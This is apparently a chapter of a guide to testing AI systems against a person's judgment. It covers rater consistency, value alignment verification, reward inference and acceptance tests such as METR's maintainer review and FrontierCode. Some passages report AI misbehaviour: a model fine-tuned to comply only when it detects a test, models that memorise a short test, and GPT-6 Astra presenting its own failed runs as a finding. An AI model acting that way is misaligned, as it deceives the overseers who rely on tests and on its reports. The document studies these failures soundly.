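That study also shows why the formula can set the ceiling too high: the formula assumes that slips are equally likely on every item. Imagine someone who is certain about half the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Her self-agreement is 75%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But no model can predict a coin toss, so the real ceiling is 75%. A tester can reduce this error by estimating self-agreement separately for clear cases and close calls.

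Estimating a person's consistency takes more repeats than one might expect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each person at least 15 to 20 items again, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. If someone agrees with herself on about 82% of 20 repeated items, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, and the ceiling could be from 78% to 99%. Twenty repeats are enough to detect a person answering at random, but not to set a precise pass mark for a model.

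### When the same mistake happens twice

The formula fails more seriously when errors repeat. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 listings, photographs taken on a bright day make a dark flat look light. The woman wants a light flat, so she says yes to all ten, and she does the same a week later. If she makes no other mistakes, her self-agreement is 100% and the formula gives e = 0. A model that had learned to judge flats by how light they look in photographs would score 100% on her verdicts, while one that correctly identified the light flats would score only 90%.

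High self-agreement shows that a person's verdicts are repeatable, not that they are right. Memory can also inflate self-agreement. A person who recognizes a listing may repeat her first answer to avoid contradicting herself, like a participant in Shankar and colleagues' study who marked an output as bad to be consistent.

Averaging has the same limitation. If each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. A tester who can afford to ask five times can therefore raise the ceiling from 90% to about 99%. For ratings on a scale, let σ be the typical size of the random error in one rating and b the error that all the ratings share. The expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

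b² + σ²/n

If a person's ratings have a random error with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points and a constant bias (b) of 5 points, one rating has an expected squared error of 125. Averaging 25 ratings reduces this to 29, but even a million ratings won't bring it below 25, because averaging doesn't remove the bias. Similarly, if a thousand shoppers all lean toward the stockings on the right, averaging their judgments will give a precise result that still favors the stockings on the right.

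Averaging across people can also remove individual differences that the tester wanted to keep. On one of the controversial kidney pairs, the answers split 53% to 47% overall, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people with fairly steady views who disagreed with each other, rather than from general indecision.

A tester can turn some shared biases into random error by varying whatever causes them. Shuffling the stockings between shoppers would spread the advantage of the right-hand position over all four pairs, and averaging would then remove it. This works only for causes the tester has thought of and can vary. Showing the woman the same sunny photographs in a different order wouldn't help, but having her visit the flats on a cloudy day might.

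## Can a short set of questions show that a model shares someone's values?

Giving repeated verdicts takes a lot of a person's time, so a tester wants to learn as much as possible from each question. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum worked out how few questions it takes to establish that an agent shares a person's values. They had in mind something like a driving test, where the examiner watches a learner on only a few well-chosen roads. In a simple world, two questions can be enough. Most of the proofs' assumptions don't hold for language models, but the proofs show what a short test depends on.

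### What counts as aligned

An agent is in some state, such as a square on a map. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. In this framework, the person's reward function represents everything the person wants.

Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-aligned (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, in every state s,

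V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy from s, and V(s) is the value of the model's policy, both measured by the person's reward. The tester chooses ε, the largest loss the person will tolerate. If ε is 0, the model must do as well as possible from every s.

Their simplest example is an island drawn as a grid. The person's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. If ε is 5, a model may take up to five extra steps on land from any starting square, but it must not cross water when a dry route is only a few steps longer.

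This standard is demanding because it applies "in every state". A policy that does well in ordinary states but terribly in one rare state isn't aligned. The standard is lenient about the model's own reward function, which can differ from the person's as long as the model's behavior is good enough.

### How a preference narrows down the weights

A tester could check every square of a small island, but not every situation on a road. Brown and colleagues get around this with features, which are measurable things the reward depends on. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum:

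reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

On the island, the features f record whether a square is goal, land or water, and the person's weights w are 50, −1 and −50. For driving, the features might include speed, position in the lane and distance to the next car. If the model's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the tester needs to learn only about the weights in that sum, which on the island are three numbers.

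A preference between two trajectories (sequences of states) puts a limit on those numbers. Let F(A) be the feature totals along trajectory A. A model with weights w prefers A to B when

w · (F(A) − F(B)) > 0

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. Suppose route A reaches the goal over eight squares of land, and route B reaches it over three squares of land and one of water. The goal cancels out, so a model prefers A only if five times its land weight is greater than its water weight. The person prefers A, because −5 is greater than −50. A model with weights of −1 for land and −4 for water wrongly prefers B, because −5 is less than −4. A model with weights of −2 for land, −100 for water and 100 for the goal gives the right answer, because its weights are double the person's and doubling every weight doesn't change any choice.

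Each possible set of weights can be pictured as a point in space. The question about the two routes divides that space with a flat plane into two half-spaces, one containing all the weights that favor A and the other all those that favor B. Every further preference makes another cut, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a wedge with its tip at zero. A model whose weights lie anywhere in the wedge will choose as the person does. This avoids the old problem that nobody can work out a model's exact weights by watching it, because many different reward functions produce the same behavior.

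To find the wedge, the tester compares the best action in each state with every worse one. A model that agrees with all these comparisons will act optimally everywhere, but most of the comparisons are redundant. For example, a model that dislikes walking but accepts five extra squares of land to avoid the water will also accept two. The tester can use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to check whether any weights would satisfy all the other comparisons but violate a given one. If none would, the tester can drop that comparison.

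On the island, this leaves two questions. One checks whether the model would rather go to the goal than keep walking around on land, and the other checks whether it would rather walk on land than go through water. If it answers both correctly, it will take a best route from every square.

### When the person can only compare

The island test starts from the numbers 50, −1 and −50, but a person who can only recognize what they want doesn't have such numbers. For this case, Brown and colleagues have the tester show the person pairs of trajectories and record which one they prefer in each. The tester then infers weights that explain the answers, using a statistical model of noisy choice similar to the Bradley–Terry formula. The tester uses those weights to generate questions with clear answers, removes the redundant ones and asks the model being tested the rest.

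The person takes part only at the beginning. After that, anyone can give the test to any number of models. The procedure therefore turns recognition judgments into a specification, and any mistake in the inferred weights becomes a mistake in the test.

Brown and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. Their tests distinguished aligned from misaligned agents with perfect accuracy, in one case with only six questions, when a program with a known reward function simulated the person. In a pilot study using real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

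The simulated person's reward was exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features. Real people may care about something the features leave out, and their labels are inconsistent. It's unclear from the 72% which of these caused the drop from 100%, or whether the errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections. This is a pilot result, so the drop matters more than the exact number.

Comparisons can mislead a tester even when people answer carefully. Someone watching clips of the island might favor a walker who stops right beside the goal, because the goal is only a step away. The inferred weights may then reward standing beside the goal, and a model that maximizes them could stand there forever. A test built on those weights could pass that model and fail one that walks to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that severe misalignment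 can result even when people confuse means with ends only slightly.

### Two queries for an infinite number of worlds

The island test covers one island, but Brown and colleagues also proved that two queries can establish ε-alignment across an infinite family of worlds, however many states the worlds have. These worlds share the same states and reward but differ in which actions are available and where those actions lead.

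For each "query" in this theorem, the tester designs an artificial world and finds out what the model would do in every state of it. One query can therefore contain thousands of choices, far more than a question about two routes.

Gambles show roughly how two such worlds could be enough. Suppose the person values the worst state at 0, the best at 1, and some other state at 0.6. In one world, the model can stay in that other state or take a gamble with a 65% chance of the best state and a 35% chance of the worst, and it should gamble. In the other world, the chance of the best state is only 55%, so it should stay. A model that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two worlds can offer gambles like these in every state.

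The proof assumes an idealized tester who can build any world and knows the person's reward for every state. An editor who can recognize a good story but can't give it a numerical score couldn't set the odds for even one gamble. So the theorem shows that the number of queries need not grow with the size of the problem, but it doesn't give the editor a test they could use.

### Agents that don't act on their values

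Brown and colleagues' exact tests assume a rational agent that always takes the best action according to its own reward. This assumption connects the model's answers to its behavior. Without it, a model could correctly prefer land to water and still move into the water because it had miscounted the squares. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that an agent or language model that has learned the right values perfectly can still act suboptimally in deployment.

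Language models break this assumption. They usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and any single answer may be right or wrong by chance.

A tester can allow for slips by replacing the sharp edges of the wedge with probabilities. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for a language model in *The Alignment Auditor*. They first used RLHF to make the model less toxic, with an automatic toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Then they tried to recover the reward from the model's outputs alone. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the detoxified model with one from the original and treated the detoxified model's completion as preferred. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each preference a probability and so allows for some exceptions.

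The result is a probability distribution over weights. It starts wide, because many rewards fit the outputs, and can narrow with each new batch of pairs. To check for shortcuts, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into the text. The inferred reward should become less certain about such text, whereas one that relies on the keywords becomes more confident. Finally, they trained the original model again with the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward.

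This is good evidence that noise alone doesn't ruin the approach. The setting was easy, though, because the "values" came from a classifier and the completions were only 20 tokens (word fragments) long. The last check also needs the real reward for comparison, which nobody has when the person can only recognize what they want. The distribution can also narrow around the wrong weights if the real reward depends on something outside the chosen features.

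### Features that nobody has listed

Everyone in the island example can tell land from water, but a written list of what makes a story or an email good would often omit qualities that people recognize but can't put into words. An alternative is to learn the features from many people's comparisons and then find out how much weight a new person gives to each.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) used simulated raters to test whether a few comparisons are enough to predict someone's choices. Each rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which allows for 8,192 different tastes. The reward model was trained only on the raters' choices between responses, so it had to learn useful features from those. The researchers then froze the features and fitted weights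 for 500 new raters. With ten comparisons from each new rater, the model predicted about 70% of their choices, and it adapted well with 30 comparisons.

The features had to come from data that recorded who made each choice. When the researchers took features from an ordinary reward model, which pools all raters' choices, fitting weights for a new rater worked no better than ignoring that rater's answers. Training on pooled choices apparently doesn't produce features that capture how people differ.

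Barreto and colleagues also analyzed how many raters such a model needs. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. Let W measure how much the model's error varies among one rater's comparisons, and B how much it varies from rater to rater. When m is large, the gap between the model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population is limited to an amount roughly proportional to

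√((W/n + B)/m)

A developer with a fixed budget should prefer many raters with a few comparisons each, because adding raters reduces every term, while asking the same raters more questions reduces only W/n.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tried a similar method on real people. They first learned their features from simulated users with opinions about seven attributes, including length. Each of 28 volunteers then compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. The other 15 paired GPT-4o's default answer with one adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

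That margin is for the whole group. For a single volunteer with 15 test comparisons, it would be about 24 points, so the study shows that the method helps people on average but can't show that the method learned any one volunteer's values.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on which ones the person sees. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of answers for which the remaining plausible weights disagree most about what the person will prefer, so either choice rules out many of those weights. In their simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

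Neither team tested whether another model shared a person's values. Their results suggest that the first half of Brown and colleagues' procedure, inferring weights from comparisons, can work for text with a reasonable number of questions. The second half is harder, partly because learned features aren't unique. A system could replace "short" and "formal" with two blends of them, adjust the weights to match, and predict the same choices. Unless two systems use the same features, comparing their weights number by number is meaningless, so the tester has to compare their choices.

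The model's values may also include something missing from the test, which is more dangerous. Suppose the island also has shells, and a model has learned to collect them. If neither of the two questions involves shells, the model will pass, and then it may swim out to the first shell it sees. Brown and colleagues' framework rules this out by assuming that the model and the person share all their features, but nobody can currently guarantee that for a language model.

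### Answers the tester has to trust

The island test relies on a model to report accurately which route it prefers. Many tests of language models work similarly. According to the survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), testers commonly write questions based on a framework of values and see how the model responds. The survey adds that testing agents, which act as well as write, also requires simulated scenarios and tasks in which values constrain what they may do.

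A tester who watches a model act doesn't have to trust its self-reports. When a tester can only observe actions, Brown and colleagues suggest heuristics such as testing the states where a wrong action would have the worst consequences. But these heuristics can miss a misaligned model, and the actions are informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if a model's behavior can depend on signs that someone is testing it, then under fairly general assumptions no finite test of behavior can single out its values. The test can only narrow them down to a group of possible values that would all produce the same behavior during testing. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of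 a test. Its behavior diverged when the prompt meant the same thing but lacked those signs.

Since Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do it. But the argument also applies to models that aren't deceiving anyone on purpose, because a model may have learned good habits that don't carry over to prompts that look unlike a test. Either way, more questions of the same kind don't help, because the model can recognize those as tests too.

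### Values that move

Brown and colleagues also assume that the person's reward stays the same. Suppose the person on the island hurts an ankle, and each square of land now subtracts 12 points instead of 1. The five extra squares of land on route A subtract 60 points, more than the 50 for a short swim. This changes the right answer to the question about the two routes, so a model that passed last week and hasn't changed since is now misaligned.

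For this reason, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes assessing alignment as an ongoing process. It also notes a serious shortage of experiments that include both people and autonomous agents. A tester can build a new test from new comparisons, but if the change came from criteria drift, the new test isn't independent of the model.

### Training to the test

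If all of Brown and colleagues' assumptions held, training a model until it passed the test would be harmless. Only weights inside the wedge produce the right answers, so a model that learned to give those answers would be aligned. The training is dangerous when the assumptions fail, because a language model can memorize the answers to six questions without behaving differently elsewhere, and a short, fixed test is especially easy to memorize.

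Developers can get a similar result without training on the test. A model that answers six two-way questions at random has a 1 in 64 chance of passing. If a developer tries 100 such models and keeps any that pass, there is a 79% chance of keeping at least one.

Fresh questions help with both problems. All pairs of routes with the same difference in feature totals put the same limit on the weights, so a tester could draw a new island every time and still test the same thing. This is harder for text, since nobody can be sure that two pairs of stories test the same preference.

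In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make freshness part of the method and do not try to find a single true reward. They describe what people want as a large collection of separate requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations and threshold for an acceptable result. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations.

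The separate thresholds fix a weakness of weighted sums. If a developer scores a car by its average performance, slightly better positioning on thousands of wide roads can outweigh a terrible response to a rare hazard. With thresholds, once the car is good enough on wide roads, further improvement there doesn't count, so it can't make up for failing the other requirement.

To test a model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw requirements at random from the collection, gather new examples for each, and accept the model only if it passes every one. The guarantee holds for any model because it doesn't depend on rational choice or shared features. However, the test takes far more than six questions. For example, testing 120 requirements with 35 examples each gives a model that clearly violates more than 5% of the requirements at most a 5% chance of passing.

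The guarantee holds only if the developers finish the model before the tester draws the requirements. If they use the results to change the model, or to choose between several models, they need a new independent test. The guarantee also covers only the collection the tester draws from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that captures what people intend, and suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones. They warn that this agent might miss the same things as the model under test, in which case neither would detect that the collection lacked a requirement about shells.

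## How should an acceptance test be designed when the standard is someone's judgment?

A tester can also ask the principal about the outputs directly instead of inferring anyone's weights. An acceptance test is a procedure, fixed in advance, for deciding from a sample of outputs whether to accept a system. When the standard is someone's judgment, the obvious test is to show the principal some outputs and count how many she accepts. That count depends on both how good the outputs are and how reliably she judges them, so the test also has to measure her reliability.

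### Asking maintainers to review code blind

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of this kind in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to real software that an automated grader checks by running tests. METR wanted to know whether the maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would accept the same repairs. It recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where developers normally review code, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions.

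METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had adopted. These were its known-good items, which a tester mixes in to measure the judge's own error. The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the 47, and would have accepted all of them if they had agreed perfectly with their projects' past decisions.

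Many of the rejections seem to have been close calls. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. They were also reviewing without the usual automatic checks, on problems that their projects had solved long ago. So the 68% reflects the conditions of the test as well as the maintainers' inconsistency. Comparing the human and AI changes is useful because both were reviewed under the same conditions.

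METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the human changes, so that a model whose changes did equally well would score 100%. On this scale, models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the division, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

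The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether pytest has unusually high standards or METR happened to recruit a strict reviewer.

### Why the maintainers said no

Each rejection came with a main reason. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed tests meant to check that.

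Recording why changes were rejected revealed progress that the acceptance rate barely showed. Claude 4 Opus got hardly more changes accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes failed only on code quality, which is usually easier to fix than the automated test failures seen with the earlier model.

The numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old and well behind today's best. The models also had a single attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. But it also had maintainers ignore whether a change came with proper tests, which made things easier for the models.

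### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Dividing by 68% corrects for false rejections, where the judge turns down an output that meets the target. It assumes there are no false acceptances, where the judge approves an output that doesn't. To allow for both, let s be the rate at which the judge accepts good outputs, f the rate at which she accepts bad ones, and p the true share of good outputs. The acceptance rate that the tester observes, A, is then

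A = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (A − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Suppose maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and, as in METR's study, 68% of known-good ones. The true share of good changes depends heavily on f:

| Bad changes the judge accepts (f) | True share of good changes (p) |
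|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 34% | 0% |

The top row shows METR's method. In the bottom row, the judge accepts bad changes exactly as often as the model's changes, so her acceptances are no evidence that any of the model's changes were good. A tester who has only known-good items can't tell these rows apart, so the test also needs known-bad items, which are outputs already established as unacceptable.

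METR collected some evidence about f while checking whether the automated grader was rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the grader, covering 27 problems, and accepted a failing change for only one problem. If the failing changes are treated as known-bad items, f is around 4%, and the correction barely matters. This evidence is weak because, with only 27 problems, the true rate could be close to 20%, and METR didn't pick the 31 changes at random. Maintainers may also find it easier to reject a change that fails its tests than one that passes them but has a subtler fault.

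The estimate of s is uncertain for the same reason. With only 47 known-good items, the 68% estimate has a confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. Even if f is zero, an observed 34% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The correction also magnifies the sampling error in A, because it divides by s − f. If the judge has reviewed 100 of the model's changes and accepted 34, the margin of error is about 9 points. The correction raises it to 16 points if s is 68% and f is 10%, and to 46 points if s and f are only 20 points apart. If the judge accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, having her review more of them won't reveal how many are good.

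The formula estimates how many outputs are good, but not which ones. In the 10% row, about 17% of the changes the maintainers accepted would be bad, and about 20% of those they rejected would be good. For someone who plans to use every output the judge approves, the 17% matters more than the corrected average.

### Where known-good and known-bad items come from

The known-good and known-bad items planted in the test should be based on the person's experience rather than on another verdict of the kind the test collects. If the woman looking for a flat marks a listing "yes" and the tester then plants it as known-good, the test measures only how often she agrees with herself. The flats she has enjoyed living in can serve as known-good items, and the one above the nightclub as a known-bad item, provided their listings look like the others in the test. A restaurant owner could use booking pages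 that have worked well for a year and ones that drove customers away.

Past acceptance is convenient but inconclusive evidence that a change is good. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is an updated set of programming tasks that the company uses to compare AI models. Each task has a reference solution, often based on a change that the project had adopted. After a careful audit, the reference solutions in 80% of the tasks differed from the adopted changes. The audits often found mishandled edge cases, and in one instance an AI agent found a security hole that had made it into the project's code. Not every difference corrected a mistake, but the maintainers may also have been right to reject some of METR's 47 human changes. If so, 68% understates how well the maintainers recognize good work, and dividing by it makes the models look better than they were.

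Known-bad items are harder to choose well, because f depends on the kind of fault. A judge may reject every story with its last page missing and accept most stories that contradict themselves halfway through. The items should therefore contain the kinds of mistakes the system is likely to make. Testers can collect outputs that someone approved and later regretted approving, or add a realistic but subtle fault to a good output. They also have to measure f again after further training on the judge's verdicts, because such training can increase false acceptance.

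The judge shouldn't know which items are planted or how many there are, but this is hard to guarantee. METR concedes that maintainers may have recognized changes from their own projects or guessed from the style that others were written by AI. If they were harsher on code that looked machine-made, their acceptance rate for human changes wouldn't show how often they would accept equally good AI changes.

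### How many outputs to judge

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the tester wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a system's outputs are unacceptable. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing n acceptable outputs in a row would be 0.95 to the power of n, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. The tester therefore needs 59 randomly chosen outputs with no failures. For a limit of 1%, the number is 299. In general, if a random sample contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of outputs.

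This rule often rejects good systems. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of producing 59 outputs without a failure. The tester can allow one failure in 93 outputs instead, which gives the same protection and raises that system's chance of passing to 76%. The tester must decide this beforehand, because adding 34 outputs after seeing a failure in the first 59 gives the system two ways to pass.

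The calculation covers only the kind of task the sample came from. The human-written changes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines, while those in an earlier METR study averaged over 500, so success on the smaller changes wouldn't imply success on the larger ones. The 59 outputs should also come from 59 different tasks, because 59 booking pages for the same restaurant provide very little evidence about other restaurants. If a rare situation matters a great deal, such as two guests booking the last table at once, the tester should sample it separately, because a random sample of 59 will probably miss it.

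Requiring 59 acceptances in a row is unreliable when the judge makes even occasional mistakes. Reviewers who accept good work 68% of the time would accept 59 flawless outputs in a row about once in eight billion tries. Even if they accepted good work 99% of the time, a perfect system would fail the test almost half the time. False acceptances make the test too lenient: if the judge misses half of all bad outputs, 59 acceptances in a row show only that the failure rate is below 10%.

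One remedy is to set the pass mark on the corrected share of good outputs, which requires a larger sample. Another is to have the judge recheck the outputs she rejected. That reduces false rejections but makes the test more lenient overall, because she may now accept bad outputs she had correctly rejected, while the bad outputs she wrongly accepted are never rechecked. A fairer version has her recheck a random selection of both accepted and rejected outputs, or applies the same rechecking to the known-good and known-bad items so that s and f describe the whole procedure.

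### Comparing outputs instead of accepting them

Judges in an acceptance test don't always give a yes or no. BASALT, a research competition that began in 2021, set tasks in the video game Minecraft where success is easy to recognize but hard to score with a formula. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four of them: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that fits the village's style. Competitors got a description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

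To score the entries, people watched recordings of two agents attempting the same task and decided which had done better. The organizers turned these decisions into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for ranking video game players. TrueSkill works on a similar principle to the Bradley–Terry model.

A good argument for judging in pairs is that relative judgments gave more consistent rankings than separate scores in several studies cited in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). The paper also gives an example of separate scores going wrong. GPT-4.1, an older language model, rated the injuries of simulated casualties from 1 to 4, and it gave a 4 both to a child with no pulse and to a child who was bleeding from the ears but making eye contact. Clinicians had given the second child a 2. Someone comparing the two cases directly would be unlikely to call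 them equal.

But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the outputs is acceptable, since the better of two backflips may still be terrible. If the principal picks an output she considers barely acceptable, the tester can compare the system's outputs with it. She still has to make one absolute judgment, but she can take her time over it, and every later judgment is a comparison. For a task with many requirements she would need several such outputs, since a house can be barely acceptable because of its roof or because of its location.

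### Approving examples of what the code should do

People can sometimes judge a small piece of behavior when they can't judge the whole output. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a programming tool built on this idea. The user writes a request in plain language, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some small tests. The tool then picks a test that some candidates pass and others fail, and asks the user about it.

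For example, a user might ask for a function that removes duplicates from a list. One candidate program keeps the first copy of each repeated item, and another deletes every copy. The tool could ask whether the list 1, 2, 2, 3 should become 1, 2, 3. If the user says yes, the tool discards the second candidate. The user has settled an ambiguity they may not have noticed in their request, without reading any code.

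In a study with 15 programmers, people who used this method were more likely to judge the generated code correctly and found the work less demanding. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which a program that knew the right answers stood in for the user. With up to five questions per problem, the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points on average. This gain is close to a best case, because real users sometimes approve a wrong test.

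Each test the user approves specifies part of what they want. It can be run against every later version of the program without asking the user again, which makes the method attractive for acceptance testing. But such a test only checks what a program returns for a given input, so it would have missed the badly written code that METR's maintainers rejected. No comparable test exists for most of what an editor likes in a story.

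### Turning maintainers' judgment into criteria

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to write down what maintainers want from code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, which had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are deliberately short, because an agent is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants from the same information a human contributor would have.

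Maintainers divided their criteria into "blockers", which would stop them from accepting a change, and less serious points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. As with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's thresholds, doing well on the less serious points can't make up for failing a blocker.

In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The screen output is identical, so no test of the program's current behavior could have caught the difference. But if someone later changes the function, for example to send warnings to a different place, the change will affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution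 scored zero.

Some criteria need a language model as grader, and others use ordinary tests in inventive ways. The graders check that the agent's own tests are useful by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A language model adapts the reference tests when a valid solution uses a different function name from the reference.

Lu and colleagues then tested the criteria on what amount to known-bad and known-good items. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If it passed, the criteria were too loose. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. If it failed, the criteria were too strict. Finally, the author wrote four solutions of varying quality to see whether the scores spread out as they should.

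This is the most thorough attempt so far to turn experts' recognition into a written standard. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an established benchmark, based on their own analysis of agents' solutions. They also make the stronger claim that a maintainer would approve any change that meets the criteria. The natural way to check this would be to use METR's method of showing maintainers an unlabeled mixture of changes that passed and failed, and seeing which they accept.

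The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a neighboring part of the code that the request didn't mention.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
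| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The 45.5% figure is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. The share that pass every blocker must be at least that high, since a failing solution scores zero and a passing one scores at most 100%. Cognition reports the pass rate separately, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a note by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scores average five attempts per task, and an attempt counts as zero if the agent looked up a solution online.

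The ranking also depends on the version. SWE-2 was third of these six on the older version and is fifth on the newer one. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria at the same time, so we can't tell from these scores which change made the difference.

Cognition doesn't rely on such scores when it chooses a model. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* quotes Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's authors, as saying "we trust no eval". Cognition has its developers with the best taste use each new model for a real day of work, then asks whether they would keep the code. Anthropic published this to promote its own model, so the account isn't neutral, but the practice makes sense as a complement to written criteria because real work involves wants that nobody has written down. It also has two weaknesses that METR's design avoids. The developers presumably know they are trying a new model, and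 the practice doesn't measure how often they keep bad code.

### Grading by hand against an employee's standard

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on Epoch AI's own work, where Epoch is the principal and already knows what it expects from its staff. The tasks include designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. A model's score is the share it meets of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

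Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee. A report could also meet most of a checklist and be worse than no report, because the points a model misses can be the ones that matter most. In a small research experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

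A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results. None met the employee standard. Leading the benchmarks didn't guarantee acceptable work, which is a good reason to grade by hand despite the effort.

The choice of tasks limits what we can learn from the result that no model met the standard. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a collection drops tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. That is reasonable for an organization deciding what to automate next, but the average score then can't measure how much of the organization's work AI can do. To track progress, a test should keep the mastered tasks.

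### When to fix the criteria and when to let them change

An acceptance test has to be fixed in advance, or the tester can move the pass mark to suit the result. But people often discover what they want by judging outputs, so criteria they write before seeing any may be wrong.

The US military ran into this problem when buying software. The National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) distinguishes "big-R" requirements, such as a system's purpose and the security it needs, from "small-r" requirements, such as what appears on a screen. Big-R requirements are usually fairly stable, but small-r requirements are nearly impossible to specify before people have used a working version, and users often dislike a system that meets every written requirement. Projects also took so long that testers could end up checking a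 system against a requirement that everyone knew was out of date.

The National Research Council recommended an acceptance team of people who would be among the system's first users. The team would work with the developers from the beginning and keep the requirements and test plans consistent with each other as both changed. This helps with details nobody can foresee. But people who have spent a year with a system may get used to its oddities and no longer react as a new user would.

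For a single principal, the same idea suggests two phases. During development, she can change her criteria as often as she likes. Attune, software built by Chopra and colleagues, supports this phase for people who use a language model to score texts such as résumés. When users disagree with a score, they can record their own, and Attune tracks how well its scores match theirs as they adjust its rules. The researchers added this tracking after watching 12 practitioners, some of whom couldn't tell whether their changes helped.

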